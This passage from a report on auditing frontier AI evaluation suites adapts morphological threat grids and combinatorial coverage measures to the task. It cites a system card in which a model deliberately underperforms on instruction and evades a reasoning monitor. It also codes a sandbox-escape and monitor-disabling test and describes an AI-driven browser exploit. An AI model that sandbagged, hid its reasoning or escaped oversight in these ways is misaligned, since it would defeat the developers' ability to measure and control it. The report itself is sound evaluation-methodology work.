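
FFI had finished its first revision shortly before Crimea and had seen no reason to change the grid. The second revision, in 2018, dropped two classes and added one called subversion. Johansen later rejected that class because it described what an attacker intended and left open what the attacker did, so almost any action short of open military force could count. The 2022 revision replaced it by rebuilding the grid from the bottom:

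| | 2006 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors × goals × methods × means | 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 | 2 × 3 × 9 × 6 |
| Configurations | 768 | 324 |
| Pairs | 176 | 135 |
| Survivors | 12 (1.6%) | 32 (9.9%) |
| Scenario classes | 6 | 9 |

The new classes include unconventional warfare, influence operations and two kinds of economic pressure. The grid was smaller, but more configurations remained, partly because one of the three goals, "achieve another gain", is so broad that it conflicts with very little. That goal appears in 23 of the 32 remaining configurations. If an auditor defines a value that loosely, such as an actor called "other malicious users", it will pass almost every check and produce gaps that nobody knows how to test.

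Johansen kept the exclusion of a full invasion, which again ruled out regime change. This time he considered other routes to it, including the possibility that threats or economic pressure might bring to power a Norwegian government willing to give up independence. He thought this far-fetched but not clearly impossible, and left it out because it depended on domestic politics that the model did not cover. That is a reasonable limit for a model, but it isn't evidence against the threat. An audit should list such cases as outside its scope so that readers don't assume they are impossible.

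Removing the single inconsistency mark against a state controlling the whole territory would restore only one configuration to the 2022 list, that of a state seeking regime change by occupying all of Norway with large-scale military force. The number of configurations an exclusion removes is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the threats it leaves out.

The 2022 report explains that it excludes the pair because Norway belongs to NATO and NATO remains stronger than Russia in conventional forces. It adds that an invasion would become a relevant threat if the alliance dissolved or survived only in name. Readers can check whether this premise still holds. FFI's *Forsvarsanalysen 2025* (2025) describes American support for Europe as less predictable since the 2024 presidential election, but also notes that other allies are investing heavily in their forces and that all the Nordic countries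 are now in NATO. These changes affect the premise in opposite directions, but they are reason enough to reassess the pair. FFI had a chance to reassess it when it revised its whole scenario portfolio in 2022 and 2023, as *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (2024) reports.

### When an exclusion assumes the answer

The Norwegian group asked what Russia could do with the forces it had. Asking the same kind of question in an audit of AI evaluations would make the audit circular. The evaluations exist to find out what a model newly enables people to do, so an assessor who excludes a pair because "this actor could not do that" is assuming the answer to what the evaluation should test.

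An auditor might be tempted to exclude the pair of lone novice and "infrastructure or the public at large", because without AI, few people with no training and little money could seriously damage a power grid or harm a large population. The pair appears in 48 configurations, and the three earlier exclusions already removed 15 of them. Marking the pair as impossible removes the other 33 and leaves 582 configurations in total. Of those 33, nine concern cyber offence, nine biological or chemical weapons, nine persuasion and six autonomous operation.

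One of the weapons configurations is a lone novice who seeks help from a public chatbot, without tools, for an attack on the public. The standard novice uplift test is built around this threat, so excluding the configuration would imply that the test is pointless.

An auditor would probably notice this error when they tried to place the test on the grid and found no cell for it. But the same exclusion also removes the threat of a novice using a team of agents to mislead the public. If the suite has no test for that threat, nothing will draw attention to its removal. So when an exclusion conflicts with an existing test, the other combinations it removes may also have been wrongly excluded.

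Ritchey's rules allow this mistake because he counts the present state of technology among the grounds for an empirical exclusion. He is careful to say that earthquakes cannot "yet" be prevented, but the difference between "not yet" and "never" seldom matters when planning a rescue service. It matters in an audit of AI tests because those tests are supposed to measure the present state of technology. An exclusion based on GPT-4 Turbo's first results on CyberSecEval 2 would have been wrong as soon as researchers built better scaffolding, before anybody trained a new model.

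Authors in this field also rule out combinations that are possible but unlikely. Ritchey and Johansen both exclude pairs they consider highly improbable. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used the method to imagine Earth's technology in a thousand years, as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets. They first describe inconsistent scenarios as logically impossible or paradoxical, but in the next sentence they count unlikely ones as inconsistent too. They wanted ten varied futures to illustrate a range, so losing an improbable one did little harm. An auditor, however, is looking for threats that other people dismissed, and many of those will seem improbable.

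Experts have confidently judged things impossible and been wrong. Johansen gives the example of the German offensive of May 1940, which came through the Ardennes. Planners had ruled out an attack there because they thought the terrain was unsuitable or impossible for mechanised forces.

A definition can conceal the same error. If the audit team defines a novice as somebody who cannot cause large-scale harm, then pairing "novice" with "public at large" is a logical contradiction, and excluding the pair seems beyond dispute. The team should define actors by what they start with, such as training, money and time, and use the evaluations to find out what they can achieve. Haqq-Misra and colleagues took a similar precaution by dividing future economies into those with scarce resources and those without, because today's economic systems might not exist in a thousand years.

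### Excluding three values at once

Sometimes an assessor's objection is too narrow to express as a pair. For example, an assessor who wants to rule out novices attacking infrastructure may be thinking only of cyberattacks. A three-way exclusion of lone novice, cyber offence and "infrastructure or the public at large" removes 9 configurations, whereas the two-way exclusion removed 33. The remaining 606 still include the weapons test.

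Narrowing an exclusion that was made for a bad reason wrongly rules out fewer combinations, but it doesn't improve the reason. The narrower exclusion is still a mistake because it is based on the same assumption, that a model cannot turn a novice into a capable attacker, which the cyber evaluations are meant to test.

Excluding a combination of three values is sometimes legitimate. Johansen warns in the 2022 report that judging only pairs will miss configurations whose values are compatible in pairs but not all together, and he asks for a critical review of the final list. The example grid contains 544 triples, so judging them all in advance would be laborious. It is more practical to read the configurations that remain after the pairwise check and look for any that make no sense.

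The triple with the model itself as the actor, cyber offence as the capability and chat without tools as the context should stay, at least as borderline, because a model could put a security flaw in code that users copy into their own software. Excluding the triple would remove 16 configurations. Each pair in it is possible, since a model can start a harmful course of action, a chatbot can help a person with a cyberattack, and a model can act in a chat by misleading the user. The full triple looks doubtful because a model that can only write replies seems unable to attack a computer. Someone working alone might not think of the copied code, which is a good reason to review doubtful survivors in a group.

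### Rules for an audit

An exclusion is safe if it follows from the definitions or from a fact that AI cannot alter. For example, a nerve agent cannot poison a database, however capable the model becomes. But AI might give a criminal gang the skill to attack a bank, so the gang's current lack of skill cannot justify an exclusion.

Some empirical facts lie between these two. If a developer's public product runs one agent at a time, the auditor may exclude the combination of public interface and a team of agents, which would remove another 60 configurations from the example grid. But the developer could change the product next month, and a determined user might build a team by hand from several accounts. The auditor therefore needs to record the date of the exclusion, its premise and what would reopen it, much as the Norwegian report names the collapse of NATO as an event that would reopen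 one of its exclusions. Whoever repeats the audit for the next model should check these premises first.

The auditor should also repeat the analysis under different judgements, as Johansen recommends, since any single mark can alter the outcome. In the example grid, treating the novice with internal access as borderline and restoring that pair raises the number of surviving combinations from 615 to 656. Excluding the novice from attacks on infrastructure and the public lowers it to 582. A gap that appears in all three versions does not depend on these two judgements. If a gap appears in only one or two, the auditor should name the judgement responsible in the report, so that a reader who disagrees with it can see how it affects the result.

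These rules leave a large grid, and no developer will build 615 evaluations. That is a fair objection to strict exclusion, but the answer is to set priorities later, by comparing the likelihood and severity of the remaining gaps. Marking a combination "impossible" hides an estimate of likelihood, so nobody can weigh it against other factors. FFI itself now separates possibility from likelihood. Forskning.no's *Ny metode skal styrke langtidsvarsling i sikkerhetspolitikken* (2026) describes a method in which FFI researchers first map possible developments 15 to 25 years ahead, then estimate how likely various trends are over the next three to five years.

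The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If the auditor wrongly keeps a pair, somebody later spends time on a threat that cannot happen, whereas wrongly excluding one removes the threat from every later step, including the ranking of threats by risk.

### Language models as judges

A language model could judge all 144 pairs in minutes. An audit team could then ask it the same questions in different words and see which answers change, to find pairs whose wording needs work. Ritchey also spends much of a human session clarifying wording, because members from different backgrounds often mean different things by the same term. The model's speed would matter more for a large grid, or for an audit that a developer repeats with every new model.

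But a model may be especially prone to the circular mistake. Much of what it has read about novices and criminal gangs describes what they managed without AI, and its knowledge of other models ends with its training data. It may therefore judge by what attackers could do in the past. Recording reasons protects less against this mistake with a model than with people, because a language model can write a fluent justification for either answer.

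The judge also has a conflict of interest if it is the model under audit or a closely related one. The model itself is one of the four actors in the example grid, so it would be judging which threats it could pose. If it is misaligned, it might mark its own best routes to causing harm as impossible.

Most of these problems concern wrongful exclusion, so it is safer to use the model to challenge exclusions than to make them. People propose which pairs are impossible, and the model looks for a case in which both values hold. For the novice with internal access, it might suggest the receptionist or the stolen password. The team can reject a poor suggestion in a few minutes, and a good one keeps a threat in the grid. The team should keep its questions at the level of categories, since a detailed account of how a novice could cause mass harm would itself be dangerous.

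The team can check how far to trust a model by judging a sample of pairs independently and comparing its marks with the model's, as it might compare the marks of two human teams. It should first examine pairs that the model excluded but the team kept. Discussion would still be necessary even if the model always agreed with the team, because people often discover while arguing over a pair that their definition of a novice, or of internal access, is too vague to use.

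## Placing existing evaluations on the grid

After the consistency check, 615 configurations remain in the example grid, and the auditor has to mark which of them the evaluation suite tests. To do this, the auditor codes each test by giving it a value on every parameter. The auditor should code what the testers did, which may differ from what they hoped to learn. For example, a developer may run a biology quiz because it worries about novices. If no novice took part, the quiz measured what the model knows but not what a novice could do with the model.

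### Reading the values from a test

The actor that a human uplift trial covers depends on who takes part. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues build each threat from an actor, a method and a target, and they ask whether the participants in a trial have the same skills and determination as the attackers they represent. For example, a student paid by the hour may give up long before a committed attacker would.

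An automated test has no participants, so the auditor infers the actor from the elicitation effort, meaning the time, money and expertise that testers spent to get the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for threats from unsophisticated actors but want more for sophisticated ones, up to the best available techniques, including fine-tuning and purpose-built tools. If testers ran a task once with a plain prompt, the result is evidence about a novice at most, even if the task came from a scenario about state actors. When testers watch for harmful actions that nobody requested, the actor is the model itself.

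The access value depends on which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were on. The released model with its filters represents the public interface. Developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse. These can stand in for downloaded or stolen weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A test of the fine-tuning interface has to use the same service as customers, including any checks on their training data.

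Context is usually the easiest value to determine because it depends only on which tools the testers provided and how many agents they ran. The auditor takes the capability and the target from the task. Most tests use a harmless stand-in, so the auditor codes what it represents. For example, a mock company network is coded as a firm. A quiz does not involve an attack, so its target is coded as unknown unless the developer explains which threat the questions represent.

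Two people should code each test separately and compare their answers. Where they disagree, either the test report is unclear or two values on the grid overlap.

### When a developer does not state a value

The auditor should look for a missing value in the developer's other publications and then ask the developer. If neither supplies it, the auditor should code it as "unknown", and the test does not count as covering any configuration that depends on that value.

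The alternative, treating an unknown value as if the test covered every option, would reward vagueness. A developer that wrote only that it had "tested the model for cyber offence" would get credit for all 180 consistent configurations that involve cyber offence, or 29% of the grid, while a developer that described the same test fully would get credit for one configuration.

Published evaluation results very often lack details about how the evaluation was run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for evaluation results, derived from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. They applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template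 or maximum output length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside party gave 16.6% of these settings and the developer gave none.

Most of those benchmarks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an auditor would find. The settings would also fill in only part of the grid. An auditor could infer something about the attacker's budget from a limit on output length, but even a complete set of such settings would not identify the attacker. The record needs a few more fields, one for each parameter of the threat.

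"Unknown" means that the published evidence doesn't give the value, though the developer may know it. An auditor with confidential access could therefore produce two versions of the grid, one from public documents and one from internal ones. If a gap appears only in the public version, the developer can close it by publishing the missing value.

### Extending a result to other configurations

An auditor can extend a test result by using it to mark a second configuration that nobody tested. For example, if specialists cannot get a model to perform a task, there is no need for a separate trial with amateurs.

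Suppose well-funded specialists give an unrestricted model good tools and try to make it attack a simulated power plant, and it fails. In the example grid, this is a test of a state programme that uses the weights and one agent for cyber offence against infrastructure. Weaker actors with less access and fewer tools would presumably fail too. The auditor could therefore extend the failure to all three human actors, to the public interface, the fine-tuning interface and the weights, and to both chat and one agent. A single test would then cover 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations, so the auditor would need good reasons for extending it.

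One requirement for extending a failure from one configuration to others is that the testers had at least the advantages of the actors in those other configurations. Unrestricted access doesn't guarantee this. An unrestricted ("helpful-only") model can score lower than the public version, even though it should be at least as useful to an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's description of the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein. On a different biological test, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. OpenAI tested both versions and used the higher score, which is the right precaution before anyone extends a failure from one kind of access to another.

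Extending a result that rests on a failure also requires that the model was trying. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as hypothetical and thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. GPT-6 Astra can do it when told to. OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This is not evidence that the model sandbags without instructions, but it weakens every extension that rests on a failure.

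A third condition concerns what failed. If the model could not do the task at all, the failure extends to weaker actors. If an uplift trial found no uplift among experts, that result may not extend to novices, because the experts may have already known what the model told them and novices would not. A trial that finds no uplift among novices also does not cover experts, who can do more with the same help.

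Successes extend in the opposite direction, to more capable actors and greater model access. If a novice completes a dangerous task with the public chatbot, a criminal group with the weights could presumably do it too. The uplift may not carry over, though, since a state programme might have managed the task without the model.

Capabilities and targets have no natural order of this kind, and a model's failure at cyber offence is no evidence about its ability to persuade. Within a domain, Goemans and colleagues suggest a shortcut, which is to test the "easiest" threats, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model cannot help with those, they think it is unlikely to help with harder ones. The shortcut works when the hard task contains the easy one, as when the same attack is tried first on an undefended network and then on a defended one. Otherwise it works only if the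 tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, and Barnett and Thiergart gave reasons to doubt that. Goemans and colleagues exclude entirely new kinds of attack from the shortcut and would rely on monitoring after release to catch them.

### Recording reasons and strength of evidence

Every extension and every exclusion needs a written reason. Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to the claims in their template, meaning specific ways a claim could turn out to be unsupported. An audit entry could take the same form: "Specialists failed with the unrestricted model, so criminal groups using the public interface would fail too. This inference is defeated if the public product gains tools that the specialists lacked."

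The auditor can also use a defeater to decide when to withdraw the mark. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the entry above, a product update could be enough to make the mark lapse.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. The levels apply to whole audits, but the idea is also useful for single marks. The auditor can note beside each mark whether it is direct or extended, which values the developer stated and which the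 auditor inferred, who ran the test, and whether anyone outside the developer has seen the logs.

Keeping these notes separate is better than combining them into one score, because a direct test with poor elicitation needs better testers, while a result extrapolated far beyond what an excellent test measured needs a new test, even though both are weak evidence.

### Bench-2-CoP and the trouble with counting questions

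Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) coded evaluations on a much larger scale in *Bench-2-CoP*, but covered only one part of the threat. They matched 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to the model characteristics listed in the EU's Code of Practice, which include thirteen capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do). The benchmarks were MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU, a huge collection of exam questions, supplied 59% of the total.

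A language model did the matching. To choose and check it, researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and compared three models' labels with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Category in the EU Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
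|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | about 105,000 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | about 36,000 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
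| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can belong to several categories. Two propensities that involve several AI systems, collusion and failures of coordination, also had no questions.

The human check supports the large numbers better than the small ones. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the researchers almost certainly never saw whether Gemini could recognise such a question. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even if the classification contained many errors. They are probably right, but because exam questions seldom test whether a model can hide from its overseers, not because of the kappa scores. An auditor who uses a language model to code test reports should check it on a sample with plenty of examples of each rare value.

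Developers may still test the capabilities that received zeros. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that major developers commonly report, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. Their survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which are not among the six benchmarks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also describes five evaluations of AI self-improvement, one of which uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a company could not show compliance with the Code by reporting its scores on well-known public benchmarks.

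Even for those benchmarks, the number of questions is a poor measure of coverage. MMLU accounts for more than 88,000 of the questions on hallucination, mostly because the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA has only 738 questions in that category, but they are designed to draw out false statements. Most of the questions about misalignment with human values are exam questions on ethical theory.

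Grouping the categories made the problem worse. Prandi and colleagues assigned several categories to each of the Code's four systemic risks and found that 88.2% of the questions fell under harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these were about hallucination and bias, while 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, were about manipulation itself.

A grid avoids this inflation because it counts configurations. Ten thousand questions about the same threat add only one mark, and adding a large trivia quiz to the suite does not reduce the coverage of anything else. Placing an evaluation on the grid also requires information that is not in its questions. A judge that reads a question about network security can identify the capability, but not the attacker, the version of the model they use or their tools, because those depend on how someone runs the test.

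### Coding two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had reason to test it thoroughly. The table codes five of the card's tests on the example grid.

| Test | Actor | Capability | Access | Target | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions | Unknown | Weapons assistance | Unknown | Public at large (inferred) | Chat (inferred) |
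| Predicting how a virus that infects bacteria evolves | Unknown | Weapons assistance | Weights (helpful-only version) | Public at large (inferred) | One agent |
| ExploitGym, 869 software flaws to exploit | Unknown | Cyber offence | Weights (safeguards off) | Unknown | One agent |
| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Unknown | Cyber offence | Unknown | Unknown | Team of agents |
| Escaping a sandbox and disabling a monitor | The model itself (on instruction) | Autonomous operation (inferred) | Developer-internal (inferred) | Developer's own systems (inferred) | One agent |

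No test in the table has all five values stated, and the actor is unknown in four of the tests. For example, OpenAI uses the virology questions to judge whether Astra could help novices create known biological threats, but the model answered them alone. It was compared with 36 virology experts, and its score of 55.8% exceeded the 31% that OpenAI treats as strong expert performance. This shows that the model has knowledge a novice would want. OpenAI treats the result as a reason for precaution and says that further laboratory trials with people might change its conclusion.

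Access is unclear for the same questions because Astra refused some of them. OpenAI also gives an upper bound of 63.1%, which counts refusals as correct answers. The lower score is closer to what a user would get from the model with its refusals in place, and the upper bound allows for someone who gets past them. For ExploitGym, the access value comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, not the card. OpenAI says there that it ran the test without production safeguards and that Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges.

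The browser attack is the hardest to place because none of the grid's human actors quite fits. Astra had web access and up to 64 subagents, and company experts supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. The humans did little more than state a goal and supply the source code and standard tools. A novice might manage that but might not be able to afford the computing. An auditor could argue that this success extends to criminal groups and states, provided they could get the same access, and would have to write that argument down.

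The sandbox test comes closest to a complete code. Testers hid a second task inside ordinary coding work and told the model to break out of its restricted environment. The test therefore measures whether the model can escape, not whether it would choose to. A second coder might also classify the capability as cyber offence, because escaping involves exploiting software flaws.

OpenAI says that in its biological threat models it considers how the obstacles differ for lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. It has written three detailed scenarios, each with a different actor, and uses them to test its safeguards. It keeps the details private because they could help an attacker, but it has shown them to selected outsiders. An auditor with the same access might be able to fill in some of the unknowns in the table.

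Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published two days before OpenAI's, makes access easier to code. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic states in each section which one it tested. There is also a helpful-only version. But the card describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive than Fable's in one place and as absent in another, so an auditor would still need to ask which filters were on during a given test.

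A mark on the grid needs a note about the strength of the evidence, because the mark alone would hide problems like those in one of Anthropic's tests. The company had the helpful-only version run an influence campaign, which codes as persuasion with access equivalent to holding the weights. The score fell in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models, and because the targets were simulated people.

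Coding the cards also shows that the example grid lacks an access value for vetted customers. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted people and organisations. OpenAI has a similar scheme for cybersecurity work and lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it considers. A real audit would have to return to the first step and add the missing value.

These codes describe the suites as they stood in September. Anthropic has since released new versions of both products, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and an auditor would have to code the new versions' tests from scratch.

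### Six tests for the example grid

Real cards leave too many unknowns for worked arithmetic, so the example uses an invented suite of six tests, each with a complete code.

| Test | What the testers do | Actor | Capability | Access | Target | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in task with the released chatbot | Lone novice | Weapons assistance | Public interface | Infrastructure or the public at large | Chat |
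| 2 | Skilled testers direct the released agent against a mock company network | Criminal group | Cyber offence | Public interface | Firms | One agent |
| 3 | People without laboratory training repeat the first task with a helpful-only model | Lone novice | Weapons assistance | Weights | Infrastructure or the public at large | Chat |
| 4 | Testers give the model long tasks in a copy of the developer's systems and watch whether it exceeds its permissions | The model itself | Autonomous operation | Developer-internal | Developer's own systems | One agent |
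| 5 | Skilled testers use the released chatbot to try to change volunteers' minds | Criminal group | Persuasion | Public interface | Individuals | Chat |
| 6 | Specialists with a large budget run an unrestricted agent against a simulated power plant | State programme | Cyber offence | Weights | Infrastructure or the public at large | One agent |

All six configurations passed the consistency check. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in access, so the developer can compare them to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the help a novice gets.

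The suite is invented, so it has no results to extend. Each test gets one direct mark. Every actor, capability and target appears in at least one test, but no test uses the fine-tuning interface or a team of agents.

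## Measuring coverage and choosing tests that raise it

The six tests in the example suite cover 6 of the 615 consistent configurations, or 1%. Any realistic suite would score low on this measure, since even sixty evaluations would cover only 10%. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have too many settings to try in every combination. They instead count combinations of two or three settings, because a single test covers many of those at once.

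### How t-way coverage works

A pair is two values from different parameters, such as a lone novice and the public interface. A configuration in the example grid has five values, so it contains ten pairs. Two-way coverage is the share of consistent pairs that appear in at least one test, and t-way coverage is the same share for combinations of t values. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it in a way that amounts to:

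t-way coverage = (combinations of t values that appear in at least one test) ÷ (combinations of t values that appear in at least one valid configuration)

The denominator leaves out both the pairs excluded directly and the pairs that other exclusions make impossible, such as "state" and "regime change" in the Norwegian grid. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, work out these implied exclusions before they look for tests. An auditor who skipped that step would report gaps that no test could close. The example grid has no implied exclusions, so 144 − 3 = 141 pairs remain.

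| Values taken together (t) | Consistent combinations | Covered by the six tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 17 | 89% |
| 2 | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| 3 | 510 | 56 | 11% |
| 4 | 898 | 29 | 3% |
| 5 | 615 | 6 | 1% |

The six tests contain 60 pairs between them, but ten are repeats, mostly because tests 1 and 3 differ only in access. A developer could truthfully quote any percentage in the last column as its coverage, so the figure means little unless the developer also gives t.

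A stricter measure is the share of parameter pairs for which the suite tests every combination of values. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) gives an example with four on-off settings and four tests. The tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values (79%), but they cover every combination for only two of the six pairs of settings (33%). This report's example suite scores zero on the strict measure. It covers between 31% and 42% of the combinations for each pair of parameters, so no part of the grid is well tested.

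### From missing pairs to new tests

Free software does this counting. Kuhn and colleagues describe CCM, a tool that NIST, the US standards institute, developed with Mexico's national metrology centre. The auditor supplies a table with one row per test and one column per parameter, and enters the exclusions as rules. CCM calculates coverage, exports the missing combinations and can add tests until coverage reaches a chosen level. It also flags tests that break a rule. In an audit, a flag means that somebody either miscoded the test or excluded a pair that can occur.

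The researchers first developed these measures for spacecraft software, whose engineers had written 7,489 tests without aiming to cover combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* reports that the tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. Most of the variables had only two values, which made their combinations easier to cover. A few dozen AI evaluations are unlikely to reach similar coverage unless they are chosen for it.

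The example suite misses 91 pairs. Thirty of them involve the fine-tuning interface or a team of agents, which no test uses. The other 61 combine values that the suite tests separately but never together, such as a lone novice and cyber offence. A checklist of individual actors, capabilities and other parameter values would reveal the two unused values but none of these 61 pairs.

One new test can cover ten missing pairs, the most any test contains. For example, a test could model a state programme that uses the fine-tuning interface to adapt a team of agents for persuasion aimed at firms. Adding it would raise coverage from 50 pairs to 60, or 43% of all pairs. Repeating test 1 with more participants would add no pairs, although it might still be a better use of the money if the first trial was small.

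A covering array is a test suite that includes every combination of t values at least once. It can be much shorter than the full list of possible tests. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, but Serra and colleagues show six tests that cover every pair of values. For the example grid before exclusions, 16 well-chosen tests cover all 144 pairs. At least 16 are needed because there are 4 × 4 = 16 actor-capability pairs and each test contains only one of them. For the same reason, covering all 544 triples takes at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests, and 64 are enough.

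Excluding pairs leaves fewer pairs to cover but can increase the minimum number of tests. In a suite of 16 tests, each of the four capabilities would appear exactly once with each level of access, so four tests would use developer-internal access. The criminal group, the state programme and the model itself would also each appear exactly once with each level of access, so they would account for three of those four tests. The fourth would have to use the lone novice, but the lone novice with developer-internal access is an excluded pair. The example grid therefore needs at least 17 tests. Nineteen are enough, because an auditor can arrange the 16-test array so that only three tests contain an excluded pair, then replace each of those with two consistent tests.

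In larger grids the shortest suite is hard to find. Serra and colleagues explain that even when every parameter has only two values, forbidding some pairs turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Most tools produce a short suite that may not be the shortest. This matters little to an auditor, because individual evaluations vary in cost far more than suites would vary in length. The developer can also keep its six existing tests. They cover 5 of the 16 pairs of an actor and a capability, so it needs at least 11 more, for a total of at least 17.

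A developer may prefer to change one value at a time, as tests 1 and 3 do with access, which software testers call base-choice testing. Starting from test 2, the developer would need 15 tests to use every value in the grid, and these would cover 66 of the 141 pairs, or 47%. A covering array of similar length covers all of them. But when two tests differ in only one value and give different results, the developer has good evidence that this value mattered. Kuhn and colleagues cite a comparison on five programs containing 128 planted faults, in which base-choice testing found as many faults as two pairwise methods, with fewer tests.

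Asking a language model for more tests would be quicker, but the new tests may have the same gaps as the old ones. *REGATTA* (2026) had three models generate 180 suites of 30 scenarios each for testing business AI agents. On average, an item on its checklist appeared in 34% of the suites, and 22 items appeared in none. A model given the list of missing pairs at least has specific gaps to fill.

### Why software testers stop at a few factors

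The case for covering pairs or triples rests on how software fails. If each fault in a program appears whenever some combination of t or fewer values occurs, a suite that covers all combinations of t values will trigger every fault. Nobody can know t in advance, so researchers have estimated it from past failures.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) bring several of these studies together in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. One examined 15 years of American medical device recalls. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less effective for the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned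 operations on a NASA spacecraft. It found over 80% of two types of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the system's engine and interfaces.

Qin and colleagues give the range across earlier studies:

| Conditions needed | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29–82% |
| 2 | 6–47% |
| 3 | 2–19% |
| 4 | 1–7% |

NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering combinations of four to six values, because pairs alone miss too much. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the evidence from six studies as "certainly not conclusive".

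The data may understate the share of complex faults. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to count the conditions, and a failure that depends on many conditions is harder to discover and probably harder to document.

Ahmed, Pahim and colleagues (2019), in *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report a case in which pairwise testing missed most failures. The system they tested, which creates disk images for virtual machines, had five parameters and only 200 configurations, so they could test them all. They ran 192 checks on each configuration, and 2,455 of the 38,400 runs failed. A pairwise suite of about 27 configurations found at most 19% of these failures. Suites covering triples found at most 29%, and suites covering combinations of four found 58%.

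But these percentages count failed runs, and one bad pair of settings can cause failures in many configurations. A programmer who sees that pair fail once can fix it everywhere. The study is more troubling for a threat audit, where there may be no single fault to fix. If different configurations need different safeguards, the developer has to know about each configuration, and a short suite will omit most of them.

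### Whether the rule carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have counted how many conditions a dangerous AI result typically requires. Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to machine learning, though mostly to systems much simpler than a frontier model. Some apply it to a neural network's internals. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one such method, DeepCT, which generates inputs to cover combinations of neurons and takes a lot of computation for large models. Experiments that vary the input are more relevant to a threat grid, because the grid describes conditions outside the model.

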